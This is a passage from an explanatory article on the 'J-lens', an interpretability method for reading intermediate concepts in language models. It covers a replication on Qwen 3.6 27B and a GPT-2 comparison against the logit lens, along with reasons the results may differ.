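| Largest 50% | 18.6 |
| Largest 20% | 22.1 |
| Largest 10% | 22.0 |
| Largest 1% | 16.5 |

Using the largest 20% of pairs improved results on word association, translation, arithmetic, poetry and spelling errors, but not on multi-step reasoning. If most pairs contribute little but noise, it is easy to improve on a plain average over all of them.

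### A replication and a failure

Researchers outside Anthropic who had seen an advance draft rebuilt the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They used 25 prompts, skipping the first four tokens of each, whose vectors were unusually long, and reproduced several of the original experiments. They also found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared at ambiguous points, such as a line break that shows a seemingly ordinary sentence is verse. In a preliminary result, pushing the vectors away from these tokens made the model worse at working out the context.

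The same researchers regard the lens as a crude approximation. It can only identify concepts that have a token of their own, and they expect it to miss some concepts and report others falsely. They consider it better for suggesting hypotheses about a model than for confirming them. They also found that, on some prompts, exchanging the intermediate concept changed the output about as much as exchanging the final answer, whereas in the Anthropic experiments exchanging the intermediate concept had worked clearly better in the layers where the lens is most informative.

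An independent tester got a very different result on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model family. The logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model (124 million parameters). In the medium model (355 million), it did better at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other. Using 150 sequences instead of 30 did not help the J-lens. Skipping the first 32 tokens improved its typical rank for the correct token in the early layers from about 8,300 to 400, which was still far worse than the logit lens.

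Most of the disagreement probably comes from what the experiments measured. The GPT-2 test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token, and Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worse than the logit lens on that measure. The tester did not look for intermediate concepts, where the J-lens has its advantage. The J-lens may also do worse at next-token ranking because it has no offset. Common tokens are a good guess for the next word in any text, and an offset can supply that guess without using h. In the early layers of Claude, the tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from its offset.

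This explanation is incomplete, because the J-lens also did worse when the tester scored predictions of the tokens two to five places ahead, where an average over later positions might be expected to help. In the medium model, it trailed by more on those tokens than on the next one. Those scores still depend on guessing the actual text, but they are evidence against the idea that the lens is simply better at predicting more distant tokens.

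The models also differ. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so there is less for a Jacobian to correct. The large improvement from skipping early tokens suggests that a few extreme activations distort the average. The teams working with Qwen 3.6 and the four open models left out these tokens from the start. Small models may also do little intermediate reasoning for a lens to reveal. Gurnee and colleagues studied only large models and say they do not know how their results change with model size. A fair test on GPT-2 would use intermediate concepts in problems it can solve.
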